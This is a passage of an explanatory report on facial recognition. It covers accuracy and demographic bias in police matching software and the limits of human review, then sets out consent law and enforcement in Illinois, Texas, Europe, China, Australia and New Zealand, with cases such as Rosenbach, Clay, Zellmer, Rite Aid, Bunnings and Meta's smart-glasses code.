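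The leading products are still improving. The supplier IDEMIA Public Security (2026) says it ranked first in NIST's August 2026 results for searches of mugshots in the gallery of 12 million, and made over 40% fewer errors in a visa and border test than its 2025 entry. In March, an algorithm from ROC entered the top five in two of NIST's one-to-one tests, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. Such rankings help a buyer choose between products, but they are of little use for judging the older version that a police force may already have.

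### The software British police were using

The National Physical Laboratory tested a 2020 version of Cognitec's software, which the company has updated several times since. The results differ sharply between groups.

| Group | False positives at 0.80 | Right person found at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.1% | 92.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 90.5% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 99.0% |
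| Black women | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 83.0% |

At a match threshold of 0.80, nearly one in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in the gallery returned a false match. Black men had few false matches at that threshold, but the software missed them most often at 0.90, when there were no false matches for anyone.

In this kind of search, a false positive mainly threatens the person in the gallery, who may become a suspect. The laboratory estimated who these people would be if searches followed arrest patterns in England and Wales. Black women made up about 1% of the arrests but 9% of the top-ranked false candidates at a threshold of 0.70. The test gallery exaggerates this effect because a sixth of its images showed Black women, far above their share of arrests. The laboratory also found that the mix of people police search for can affect who appears among the candidates more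 than the algorithm's bias does.

According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test, police forces run about 25,000 searches a month against roughly 19 million custody images. The *Summary* says that the setting police use returns the true match in over 99% of searches where there is one, and that some groups are more likely to be wrongly matched "in a limited set of circumstances". In the laboratory's results, the software found over 99% of people only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large. The police gallery is also about 100 times the size of the test gallery, so if false positives increase with gallery size in this software, they will be much more common than in the test at the same threshold.

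The police had already tried a measure against the bias. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces knew of the bias for more than a year and successfully lobbied to reverse the measure because it produced fewer potential suspects. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), learned of the bias only in late November 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier.

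The Home Office has bought a replacement from Idemia. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the new software made no errors for any group at thresholds between 3052 and 3981 (Idemia uses a different scale). Group differences returned outside that range. At 7727, for example, the software found 97.4% of Asian volunteers and 92.5% of Black volunteers. In its *Summary* (2025) of this test, the Home Office promises to choose the settings using these results and other evidence.

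This is a large improvement. However, finding no false positives in about 3,900 searches is still statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 1 in 1,300, and perhaps higher, because the same 401 people supplied all the pictures. Those pictures were also sharper than much of the CCTV and doorbell footage that police search with.

The laboratory's verdict on whether live facial recognition software is fair can depend on the size of the watchlist. At a threshold of 50 and with 18,000 faces on the list, the laboratory expects the Corsight software to raise a false alert for about 1 in 375 Black women. Police guidance suggests keeping the false alert rate below 1 in 1,000, so the laboratory judged the software "not equitable" with those settings. With 1,800 faces on the list, the rate falls to about 1 in 3,700 and the software passes.

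At 55, the laboratory found no statistically significant differences between groups and judged the software equitable with both lists. But that finding rests on the same seven false alerts, set off by three people, none of whom was white. With so few alerts, the test could easily have missed a real difference. An earlier test of NEC's live software showed a similar pattern, according to ID Tech, with no false positives at a threshold of 0.64 but a significant imbalance affecting Black people at 0.58 and below.

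### Does a human check remove the errors?

The Home Office's main answer to these figures is that people make the decisions. A trained operator examines each possible match, and an investigating officer then reviews it along with the other evidence. The National Physical Laboratory tested only the algorithms, so its results can't show how many false positives these checks catch.

Edakoth and colleagues tested a simpler version of the human check. They ran four commercial algorithms on good portrait photographs of about 2,000 people and picked out pairs of strangers that each algorithm would wrongly match. Then they showed the pairs to 801 volunteers with no training in comparing faces. Each volunteer judged 12 pairs, nine of strangers and three of the same person, on a seven-point scale from certainly different to certainly the same. The researchers did not tell the volunteers what the algorithm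 had decided.

The pairs of strangers came from three bands of difficulty. An algorithm set to a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 would wrongly match the pairs in the easiest band, but one set to 1 in 10,000 would not. The pairs in the hardest band would still match at 1 in 100,000, but not at 1 in a million. The volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches in the easiest band and 21% in the hardest. Their error rate also varied almost twofold between algorithms of similar accuracy.

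Reviewers do worse at strict settings because a high threshold has already removed the obvious mistakes, and the remaining pairs of strangers look very much alike. Even so, moving from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 cuts the algorithm's false matches a hundredfold, while reviewers let through about two and a half times as large a share of the false matches that are left. On these figures, the algorithm and reviewers together would make roughly 40 times fewer false matches, so the reviewers' worse performance is not a reason to choose a low threshold.

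The volunteers also recognised only 67% of the true pairs, so they would have rejected a third of the algorithm's correct matches. If they had reviewed the 28 alerts from the imaginary street as accurately as they judged pairs in the hardest band, they would have accepted about two of the ten false alerts and 12 of the 18 true ones, and the police would have missed six people they wanted.

Some features of the study probably made the volunteers look worse than typical reviewers. The researchers chose the most similar pairs of strangers in each band, and the lowest-scoring true pairs from above all three bands. There were also three times as many pairs of strangers as true pairs, which may have encouraged the volunteers to answer "different". Trained examiners would probably do better.

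Other features suggest that errors could be more common in police work. Police often work with much worse pictures, and a larger gallery contains closer lookalikes. Police reviewers also usually know that the software has suggested a match, and earlier research suggests that knowing this can make people less likely to notice its errors. Human reviewers have missed mistaken matches in practice, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026.

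The study therefore supports the claim that human review catches most false matches, but not that it catches all of them. Edakoth and colleagues recommend that buyers consider both how few mistakes an algorithm makes and how well people can catch the particular mistakes it does make. Standard accuracy tests do not measure how well people catch them.

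## What consent does the law require before a face is scanned?

In many places, an organisation needs permission before it makes a template of somebody's face, even if its face-matching system never makes a mistake. The best-known American rule is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008, which lets people sue even if they have lost no money. European and Chinese law also rely on consent, but they put more weight than Illinois law does on whether the person could really have refused.

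### The duties under BIPA

If the concert hall that scans its members at the door were in Chicago, it would count as a "private entity" under the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) and would have to comply. Ana's bank would not, because the Act exempts financial institutions that fall under a federal privacy law, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999. State and local agencies, including the police, are also exempt, and so are their contractors while working for them. The contractor exemption did not protect the railway operator Union Pacific from truck drivers who sued over fingerprint scans, according to *State contractor exemption doesn't shield UP from truckers' IL fingerprint scan suit* (Bilyk, 2026).

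The Act covers a "scan of hand or face geometry" but not photographs, so the hall can keep an ordinary membership photograph of Ana without her signature. The hall's duties under the Act begin when its software makes a template of her face.

The hall needs a public, written policy on how long it keeps templates and how it destroys them. It must destroy Ana's template once the template has served its original purpose or within three years of her last contact with the hall, whichever comes first. If she cancels her membership, the hall probably can't keep the template for three years in case she comes back, because the template's purpose has ended.

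Before making the template, the hall must tell Ana in writing that it is collecting or storing the template, for what specific purpose and for how long. It also needs her *written release*, meaning informed consent given on paper or by electronic signature. Only the person whose face it is, or a legal representative such as a parent, can give the release, so Ana can't sign for Bea, who is standing behind her in the holiday photograph. A notice that mentions only entry at the door doesn't cover the search that a guard runs after a fight in the bar.

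The hall may not sell, lease, trade or otherwise profit from the templates, even if Ana consents. It may disclose her template to someone else if she consents. Without her consent, it may do so only to complete a financial transaction she asked for, to obey a law, or to comply with a valid warrant or subpoena. It couldn't give the members' templates to a police officer who simply asked for them.

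The hall must also protect the templates with the care that is reasonable in its industry, and at least as well as it protects other sensitive data, such as account numbers and passcodes.

The Act gives employees much less protection than customers. An employer can make signing the release a condition of employment, so if the hall installed a time clock that scans faces, it could require its bar staff to sign in order to keep their jobs.

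Anyone "aggrieved" by a violation can sue. A court can award $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or the person's actual losses if those are higher. It can also make the company pay the lawyers' fees and change its practices.

### Suing without having lost anything

Alexander Rosenbach was 14 when he went on a school trip to Six Flags Great America, an amusement park in Illinois, in 2014. His mother had bought him a season pass online, and the park scanned his thumb to complete the sign-up. When he came home, she asked for the paperwork, and he told her the park did "it all by fingerprint now". According to the complaint, neither of them had received a written notice or signed a release. The park kept his data even though he never went back.

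Six Flags argued that Alexander could not sue because he had suffered no actual damage. The Illinois Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entm't Corp* (2019). The judges pointed out that when the legislature wants plaintiffs to prove damage, it says so, as it did in the state's consumer fraud law, but BIPA has no such requirement. BIPA gives people control over their biometric data, including "the power to say no by withholding consent", and a company that collects the data without asking has already taken that power away.

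The US Constitution also requires anyone who sues in federal court to have a concrete injury. Facebook relied on this rule when Illinois users sued over Tag Suggestions, a feature it launched in 2010. The software made a template of each face in an uploaded photograph and compared it with stored templates of users whom somebody had already tagged. If it found a match, Facebook could suggest the person's name.

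In *Patel v. Facebook* (2019), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered whether BIPA protects a concrete interest or only a procedure, and whether the alleged violation harmed that interest or put it at real risk. The judges found that the Act protects privacy, and that making a template without consent itself invades a person's private affairs. In an earlier case, the same court had found no injury when a car park printed a customer's full card expiry date on a receipt, because only the customer saw it. Facebook, by contrast, had the templates on its own servers.

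The ruling allowed the users to sue as a group, but it didn't decide whether Facebook had broken the law. Facebook then settled for $650 million, and a judge approved the deal in 2021. About 1.6 million people had filed claims, and the judge expected each to receive at least $345.

### $5 billion or $10 million

Latrina Cothron, who managed a White Castle restaurant in Illinois, sued the company because it required employees to scan their fingerprints to see their pay stubs. Employees did this repeatedly, so the courts had to decide whether only the first unlawful scan gave rise to a claim or every one did. In February 2023, the state's highest court ruled four to three that every unlawful scan gave rise to a new claim, as Insurance Journal's *Illinois Supreme Court* (2023) reported.

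Suppose an employer scans the faces of 10,000 workers 500 times each, about a year of clocking in and out, without ever obtaining releases. The maximum damages then depend almost entirely on how a court counts violations.

| Counting method | Violations | At $1,000 each | At $5,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per scan | 5,000,000 | $5 billion | $25 billion |
| Per person | 10,000 | $10 million | $50 million |

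White Castle estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion. According to JD Supra, the dissenting judges warned of "annihilative liability" and argued that workers would now have a reason to put off suing while the damages grew. The majority worried that if only the first scan counted, a company that had already broken the law would have "little incentive to course correct", a phrase that McDermott Will & Emery's *Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) Update* quotes from an earlier ruling in the case.

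White Castle settled for $9.4 million, less than 0.1% of its own $17 billion estimate (Szalinski, 2024, *Judge dismisses biometric data privacy lawsuit citing revised state law*). The National Law Review notes that the majority had also held that damages are discretionary and that nothing in the Act suggests it was intended to ruin businesses. But a company deciding whether to settle could hardly count on a judge to limit the damages.

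The court had invited the legislature to clarify the law, and an amendment took effect in August 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same biometric data from the same person by the same method now commits a single violation, and the person can recover damages at most once. The same rule applies to repeated disclosures to the same recipient. The employer in the example could therefore owe $10 million for collecting the scans and perhaps another $10 million if it also sent them to a payroll company without consent.

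The amendment weakens the incentive the majority wanted to preserve. Once an employer has unlawfully scanned a worker, further scans of that worker add nothing to the damages for collection. A court can still order the employer to stop, and each new employee adds another possible claim.

### Clay and the cases already in court

The legislature didn't say whether the limit applied to lawsuits filed before August 2024. In November 2024, Elaine Bucklo, a federal judge in Chicago, applied the amendment to a pending case by John Gregg, a former employee of a trucking company. This cut the most he could recover to $15,000, and she dismissed the case because federal courts require more than $75,000 to be at stake in suits of this kind. In March 2025 she withdrew that decision and held that the amendment did not apply to older cases, according to Paul Hastings' *7th Circuit Confirms BIPA Amendment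 Has Retroactive Application*.

The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, decided Gregg's case together with two others on 1 April 2026 as *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Co.* One plaintiff's claim could have counted as either one violation or 1,500, and 1,500 would have been worth up to $7.5 million, according to Mondaq's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive*.

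Under Illinois law, a change to people's rights and duties normally applies only to the future, but a change to remedies also applies to pending cases. The three judges unanimously held that the amendment changed only a remedy. According to DLA Piper's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA's 2024 Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026), they relied on two features of the text. The legislature put the limit in Section 20, which deals with damages, and left the duties in Section 15 unchanged. The new wording also limits a person's "recovery" and doesn't permit any conduct that the Act used to forbid.

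The plaintiffs replied that Cothron's case had already made every scan a separate violation, so turning thousands of violations into one must be a change of substance. The argument was reasonable, and several state courts had agreed that the amendment was substantive. The Seventh Circuit answered that the Cothron ruling decided when the time limit for suing starts to run and did not define "violation" for the purpose of damages. It added that the plaintiffs never had a guaranteed sum to lose, because judges may choose to award nothing. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) treats that discretion as further support for calling the change remedial.

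*Clay* binds federal trial courts in Illinois but not state courts. No Illinois appellate court had ruled on the question when *Clay* was decided, and Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* warned that state judges might take a different approach. Lawyers still expected the decision to reduce settlements, according to Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026).

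Damages counted per person can still add up to billions of dollars. *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* (Young, 2026) reports that up to 6.5 million people in Illinois could each seek $5,000 from Apple over the face groups in its Photos app, a total of $32.5 billion. At the lower rate of $1,000, the total would be $6.5 billion. In June 2026 a judge allowed the case to go ahead as a class action, and in July the Seventh Circuit refused Apple's appeal. Neither ruling decided whether Apple had broken the law.

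### Texas leaves the suing to the state

Texas has had a similar law since 2009. A company must inform people and get their consent before capturing a scan of their face geometry for a commercial purpose, but the consent doesn't have to be in writing. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $25,000 per violation, five times the highest fixed award in Illinois.

For 13 years no Texas attorney general sued under the state's biometric privacy law. In 2022 the state sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, largely over the same tagging feature as in the Illinois case, and in July 2024 Meta agreed to pay $1.4 billion over five years. In May 2025 Google agreed to pay Texas $1.375 billion. That settlement also covered claims about location tracking and private browsing, so it doesn't show how much Google would have paid over the face and voice data alone.

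Meta paid Texas more than twice what it had paid Facebook users in Illinois. A determined public official can punish a company as hard as a class action can. But the Texas settlements went to the state, not to the people whose faces the companies had scanned. Under this system, people also have to wait for an official to act.

Under a Texas amendment that took effect in January 2026, a company can't treat the mere presence of someone's picture on the internet as consent unless that person made the picture public. The amendment also exempts the training of AI systems, as long as nobody uses the system to identify a specific individual.

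### When a face image counts as biometric data in Europe

Under the GDPR, every recognisable photograph of Ana is personal data, but it is not always biometric data. Article 4(14) defines biometric data as the result of "specific technical processing" of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics, if the result can "allow or confirm" their unique identification. Recital 51, an explanatory note at the front of the regulation, confirms that a photograph qualifies only when it is processed in this way.

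The definition therefore covers the template that the hall makes from the picture of Ana on its website, but not the picture itself. Because the definition includes the word "confirm", it covers one-to-one verification as well as searches. It doesn't cover software that only counts faces without making templates.

Article 9 of the GDPR forbids processing biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" a person unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent. Others cover certain duties under employment law and reasons of substantial public interest. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed another for some kinds of verification. An organisation also needs one of the legal grounds that the GDPR requires for any use of personal data.

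*Explicit* consent means a clear statement, such as a signed form or a ticked box beside a sentence about face scanning. Walking past a sign at the entrance isn't enough. Consent must also be specific, informed and freely given, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. If the hall admits members only by face scan, their consent will be hard to defend as freely given, because anyone who refuses misses the concert. A second door where staff check membership cards would solve most of the problem.

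### Why consent fails at school and at work

In a three-week trial in autumn 2018, an upper secondary school in Skellefteå, northern Sweden, used facial recognition to take attendance for 22 pupils. Their guardians had given explicit consent, and the pupils could opt out.

Sweden's data protection authority nevertheless fined the municipality 200,000 kronor, about €20,000, in August 2019. It found the consent invalid because pupils depend on their school for grades and other things, and so cannot refuse freely. It also found that the school could have taken attendance in less intrusive ways. BIPA would probably not have applied to a public school like this one, because it exempts local government.

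The British case concerned Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres. In February 2024 the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, ordered the company and several associated trusts to stop using facial recognition and fingerprint scans to record working hours. They had processed the biometric data of more than 2,000 employees at 38 sites. The ICO also told them to destroy any data the law did not require them to keep.

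Serco Leisure argued that it needed the scans to run its employment contracts and meet its legal duties as an employer. It did not rely on consent. The ICO said the scans were unnecessary because the company could have used identity cards or fobs, and that it had not offered staff a clear alternative. It also said employees were unlikely to feel able to refuse, given the imbalance of power between them and their employer.

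An employer can't easily justify the scans under these rules. If it relies on consent, it has to show that staff could refuse without suffering for it. If it claims that the scans are necessary, it has to explain why a card wouldn't work. In Illinois, the same employer could comply with BIPA by giving the required notice and putting the release in the employment contract. BIPA ensures that workers know about the scanning, but it does little to help a worker who doesn't want it.

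### China's 2025 rules

China's rules on facial recognition took effect on 1 June 2025. The Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, issued them with the Ministry of Public Security. The rules require an organisation to have a specific purpose and a sufficient need for face data, and to choose the method that affects people least.

If the organisation relies on consent, people must give it voluntarily, explicitly and separately from any other agreement, and they can withdraw it. For children under 14, a parent or guardian has to consent. If another method would serve the same purpose, face recognition can't be the only way to verify someone's identity, and anyone who declines must have a reasonable and convenient alternative.

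Face data must normally stay on the device that captures it. An organisation may send the data over the internet only if the person separately consents or another law provides for it. The concert hall, whose system sends every picture to a cloud provider, would therefore need a second consent from each member. An organisation that holds face data on 100,000 people must register with the provincial authorities within 30 working days.

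Consent does little to limit cameras in public places, because China's rules allow them where they are needed for public security and marked with a sign. The rules also exempt research and the training of algorithms. On paper, an office worker in China who would rather use a key card may have a stronger right to refuse a face scan than one in Illinois, but neither can use these laws to avoid a police camera in the street.

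### Does the cloud provider need consent too?

AWS's contract requires its customers to obtain consent on behalf of AWS as well as themselves, possibly because BIPA's wording does not limit its duties to the company that deals with the person. Any private entity that collects, captures or "otherwise obtain[s]" biometric data must obtain a release, and any entity "in possession" of the data has duties on retention, sale, disclosure and security.

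Courts have mostly asked whether the defendant had or controlled the data. In *Barnett v. Apple*, Apple escaped liability for the optional face and fingerprint recognition on its devices because the data stayed on the devices, outside its control, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *2023 Case Report* (2023). Samsung won a similar case because phone and tablet users had not plausibly alleged that it had their data, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*. Bloomberg Law's *Popeyes Beats Biometric Suit Over Workplace Fingerprint Scans* (2026) reports that Popeyes defeated a fingerprint claim in March 2026, at least for now, because the employee had not shown that the chain was responsible for scans at a franchisee's restaurant.

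In the lawsuit over Apple's Photos app, the plaintiffs say that since 2017 Apple has synced face data between devices through its own servers, and therefore collects and stores it. According to Young, Apple answers that it can't access the face templates and doesn't know whose faces are in anyone's albums.

None of these cases concerned a rented face-matching service, but a provider such as AWS would find it harder to use Apple's defence. AWS's software makes the templates, and AWS stores them when a customer builds a face collection. Such a provider should probably assume it needs a release. It doesn't have to contact Ana itself, since the hall can give her a form that names both companies.

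The GDPR is clearer. The hall, as controller, needs a legal ground and an exception under Article 9. A provider that only follows the hall's instructions doesn't need separate consent, but one that also uses the pictures to improve its own products needs a separate legal justification for that use.

### Do the lawsuits do more harm than good?

Businesses complain that BIPA mainly enriches lawyers. In the Facebook settlement, the lawyers received $97.5 million, and no user received more than a few hundred dollars. Danielle Kays, a lawyer who defends companies, told Szalinski that the lawsuits haven't shown how violations harm people, for example through a data breach. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents businesses, had urged the Seventh Circuit to limit damages in pending cases.

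BIPA may also deter uses that hurt nobody. Amazon's "virtual try-on" tool finds a shopper's facial features to show how lipstick or glasses would look. In December 2025, the Seventh Circuit allowed a lawsuit over the tool to proceed on behalf of more than 100,000 people, according to Maatman and Zmick in *Seventh Circuit Affirms Certification Of BIPA Class*. At $1,000 each, Amazon could owe over $100 million for a feature meant to sell make-up, not to identify anyone. The GDPR's ban might not apply to such a tool, because it applies only when the purpose is to identify somebody, whereas BIPA's definition of a biometric identifier simply lists a scan of face geometry.

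In *Rosenbach*, the Supreme Court of Illinois explained why people can sue before they suffer harm. People can't replace their faces or fingerprints after a leak, so a law that made them wait for damage would protect them too late. The judges also noted that private lawsuits are the Act's only means of enforcement and that compliance should be cheap. To comply, the concert hall would need a published policy, a notice and a signature at enrolment. Amazon could ask shoppers for an electronic signature before the camera opens.

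This reply justifies the right to sue better than it justifies the amount of damages. A shopper who tried on lipstick for ten seconds has lost less than someone whose template sits in a searchable gallery, yet both can ask for the same $1,000. Judges can award less, and the 2024 amendment has removed the most extreme totals. Illinois could reduce the remaining mismatch by setting lower damages for tools that never identify anyone. Leaving enforcement to officials would risk long delays, as the 13 years before the first lawsuit in Texas suggest.

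## What happens to people who were never asked?

Consent rules work only if an organisation can ask people before it scans them. This is easy when Ana opens her bank account, because the bank knows whom to ask and can wait for her answer. If she refuses, the bank can send her to a branch with her passport, without making a template of her face.

Suppose Ana has signed the concert hall's release but Bea, who comes with a paper ticket, has not. The door camera films both women, and the hall's software has to compare both faces with the gallery to find out which of them is a member. The hall learns that Bea never agreed only after it has scanned her, so it can delete her template straight away but could not have asked her first.

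The hall could avoid this by giving members a separate entrance, so that only people who have signed walk past the camera. Nobody can divide a photo library or a street this way.

### Strangers in other people's photographs

Google Photos groups the faces in Ana's photo library, including those of people who don't use Google. If Bea appears in Ana's photos, she cannot control Ana's account settings and may never learn that the app has grouped her face or that Ana has named the group. Google could hardly ask for Bea's consent, because it would first have to identify her. In 2022 Google agreed to pay $100 million to settle a lawsuit over the app's face recognition.

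Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but friends had uploaded photographs of him, and Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature made what the company called a "face signature" from them. He sued in 2018, arguing that Facebook broke BIPA by doing this without his consent, as the law firm Hunton explains.

The trial judge ruled for Facebook, reasoning that BIPA can't cover non-users because a company has no workable way to get their consent. In June 2024 the Ninth Circuit rejected that reasoning but still ruled for the company, according to the Security Industry Association's *Key Dismissal of BIPA Case Upheld in Federal Court* (2024). The three judges described a face signature as "a string of numbers that represents a particular image of a face" and held that BIPA doesn't cover Facebook's signatures because the signatures can't identify anyone (MediaPost's *Court Sides With Meta In Biometric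 Privacy Battle Over 'Face Signatures'* quotes the opinion). According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the judges relied on a statement from Facebook's side that nobody can reverse engineer the numbers, so non-users' faces remain anonymous to the company.

This reasoning fits Facebook's design better than face matching in general. No template identifies anyone until somebody compares it with a named one. Zellmer's signature stayed anonymous because Facebook had no named template of him and, according to Severson & Werson's *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc. (9th Cir. 2024) 104 F.4th 1117*, did not store the signature. The reasoning is harder to apply to a photo app that keeps a stranger's face group for years and lets the library's owner name it. The judges limited their ruling to "the record before us".

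The pending Illinois lawsuit over Apple's Photos app concerns stored groups of this kind, and the judge doesn't have to follow the Ninth Circuit. The law professor Goldman (2024) points out in *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit* that a federal court in the west is not the leading authority on an Illinois statute. He expects BIPA litigation to slow down a lot if other courts adopt the Ninth Circuit's ruling.

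### Rite Aid's false alarms

A shop that uses face recognition software to spot thieves has to compare everyone who comes in with its watchlist. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid did this between 2012 and 2020. It used the software in hundreds of stores, according to Inside Privacy, and did not tell customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rite Aid Banned From AI Facial Recognition by FTC After Misuse* (2023).

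The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, accused Rite Aid of running the system carelessly. The company had filled its watchlist with tens of thousands of poor-quality images from sources such as security footage and social media. VentureBeat reports that the software produced thousands of false positives, sometimes matching customers to suspects from thousands of miles away. Employees followed and sometimes humiliated people the software had wrongly identified, according to The Record's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using AI facial recognition following abuses*.

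The FTC also accused Rite Aid of failing to test the system's accuracy once it was running and of training staff badly. A later version of the software let employees report a "bad match". Rite Aid required them to do so but didn't check that they did.

Rite Aid settled in December 2023 and agreed not to use facial recognition for five years. If it starts again after that, it must monitor the risks. The company said it had only piloted the technology in a limited number of stores and had stopped more than three years earlier.

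The FTC based its case on Rite Aid's alleged failure to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, not on the lack of consent, so the settlement leaves open whether a more careful shop could legally scan everyone.

### Bunnings and Kmart

In Australia, a company normally needs consent to collect biometric information. Bunnings, a chain of hardware stores, used facial recognition in 62 stores at various times between 2018 and 2021 to spot people it linked to violence or theft. In November 2024 Carly Kind, the country's Privacy Commissioner, ruled that Bunnings had broken the Privacy Act. According to Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all*, she found that customers had not consented, that signs were unclear and sometimes missing, and that scanning everyone went beyond what the problem required.

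Bunnings appealed. According to the law firm Gadens, the Administrative Review Tribunal decided on 4 February 2026 that the company could scan customers without their consent, because it had evidence of repeated violence, threats and serious theft. The Tribunal also considered the size and layout of the stores, and that they sell tools a customer can use as weapons, such as axes and drills.

The Tribunal upheld the other breaches. Bunnings had not properly told customers about the scanning, and it should have carried out a "formal, structured and documented" risk assessment, according to the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC). Bunnings may continue using the system if it fixes its notices and privacy policy.

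If a customer matched nobody on its list, Bunnings' software deleted their data after an average of 4.17 milliseconds, according to Mallesons' *Proceed with caution! Privacy lessons from Bunnings & Privacy Commissioner*. The Tribunal held that this still counted as collecting biometric data, so Bunnings needed a legal justification for scanning every customer, not only the people on its list. The outcome was nearly the opposite for Zellmer, whose short-lived signature fell outside the Illinois law.

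Kind did not appeal, but told retailers to treat the ruling as "a useful case study, rather than a green light". She had also ruled against the retailer Kmart in August 2025, and that decision remains under review. The OAIC says the Tribunal plans hearings for early 2027, so it is still unclear how far the Bunnings exception extends to other shops. The share of Australians who call facial recognition one of their biggest privacy risks rose from 27% in 2023 to 45% in 2026.

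### 226 million scans in New Zealand

Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand supermarket cooperative, tried to measure the effect of a watchlist. It ran facial recognition in 25 supermarkets from 8 February to 7 September 2024 and planned to compare them with a similar number of stores without the technology, according to Scoop.

The cooperative designed its safeguards with advice from the national privacy regulator. Each store kept its own watchlist, which was for people who had behaved in seriously harmful ways, particularly violently. Staff could not add anyone under 18 or anyone they thought vulnerable. Two trained employees had to check each alert before acting on it. During the trial, the cooperative raised the threshold from 90% to 92.5%. (The regulator called this the likelihood that the images matched, but it was probably a similarity score.)

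The table combines counts from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025) with estimates by Scarlatti, an analytics firm that Foodstuffs paid to evaluate the trial. Scarlatti's figures come from Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use*.

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Face scans, including repeat scans of the same person | 225,972,004 |
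| Alerts | 1,742 |
| Alerts confirmed as matches | 1,208 |
| Wrong people approached by staff | 9 |
| Serious incidents averted | about 100 |

The cameras made about 42,000 scans per store per day and raised one alert for every 130,000 scans. The system deleted 99.999% of the scanned faces within a minute.

Scarlatti estimated that the system reduced serious harm, such as assault and abuse, by 16%. It attributed about half of the reduction to staff approaching repeat offenders, and the rest to offenders staying away. The estimated 100 incidents prevented come to about four per store over seven months, or one for every 2.3 million scans. This is a real benefit to an employee who would otherwise have been punched, and most of the people scanned lost very little, provided that the deletion worked as described.

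The 16% figure is less certain than it looks. According to Sagen's *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a critical article that draws on the regulator's full report, stores without facial recognition gradually reported less data, so the evaluators had to change their method during the trial and compare how outcomes changed over time. The stores were also not assigned at random, so some other difference between the two groups could explain part of the effect.

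The error count is uncertain too. Foodstuffs says it was right over 98% of the time, although staff confirmed only 69% of the alerts. It probably counted as errors only the cases where staff approached the wrong person. The regulator found up to 13 failures of the checking process and another 104 cases in which the stores' notes were incomplete or unclear. Sagen adds these together to get 117 potential failures. That overestimates the mistakes, since many of the 104 cases may have been correct matches, but the records are too poor to show how many.

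Staff at a store in Rotorua mistook a woman for a thief and made her leave. She took her case to the Human Rights Review Tribunal, claiming that facial recognition is discriminatory, according to iStart's *Fighting violence with facial recognition*. Foodstuffs' trial of the technology can't show whether she is right, because the company did not record the ethnicity of the people it misidentified. The regulator said it could not be fully confident that software trained overseas treats Māori and Pacific people fairly.

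In June 2025 the Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, found that the trial had complied with the Privacy Act. He said the intrusion was high, because the cameras capture every visitor's face, but the safeguards had reduced it to an acceptable level.

### Meta's code for smart glasses

A shop that scans faces can at least put up a sign. Someone wearing camera glasses carries the scanner from place to place, and the people they look at may not notice it.

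Meta sells such glasses under the Ray-Ban and Oakley brands. In June 2026 the magazine WIRED found code for an unreleased face recognition feature, internally called NameTag, in the glasses' companion app. *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) describes three AI models that Meta had been putting on users' phones since January. Together, these models turn faces in the camera's view into templates, which the app can compare with those stored on the phone. If Meta had switched the feature on, the app would apparently have alerted the wearer when it recognised someone. People had downloaded the app more than 50 million times.

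By May, Meta had renamed the feature "Connections" in the app and added text inviting wearers to "remember the people you met". The company told WIRED that it was only exploring such features, had shipped nothing to consumers, and was not building a central database of faces. It removed the code a day after the article appeared but denied that the article was the reason (Constantin, 2026, *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*). A late-September blog post, SmarterArticles' *Meta Built Face Recognition for Smart Glasses* (2026), mentions no relaunch.

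Keeping the templates on the phone would have limited what Meta could learn and might have given it the defence that worked in *Barnett v. Apple*, but it would not have protected a stranger on a train. Constantin reports that the system also stored unrecognised faces on the phone. This goes further than the temporary signatures in Zellmer's case, because a wearer who later learned a stranger's name might have been able to attach it to a face the app had already stored.

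Only the wearer could ask for permission before the glasses scan a face, but they can't get permission from everyone in a railway carriage before looking up.

### Can anyone validly consent to facial surveillance?

The philosopher Evan Selinger and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog argue in *The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance* (2019) that asking people would not help, because no one can validly consent to facial surveillance.

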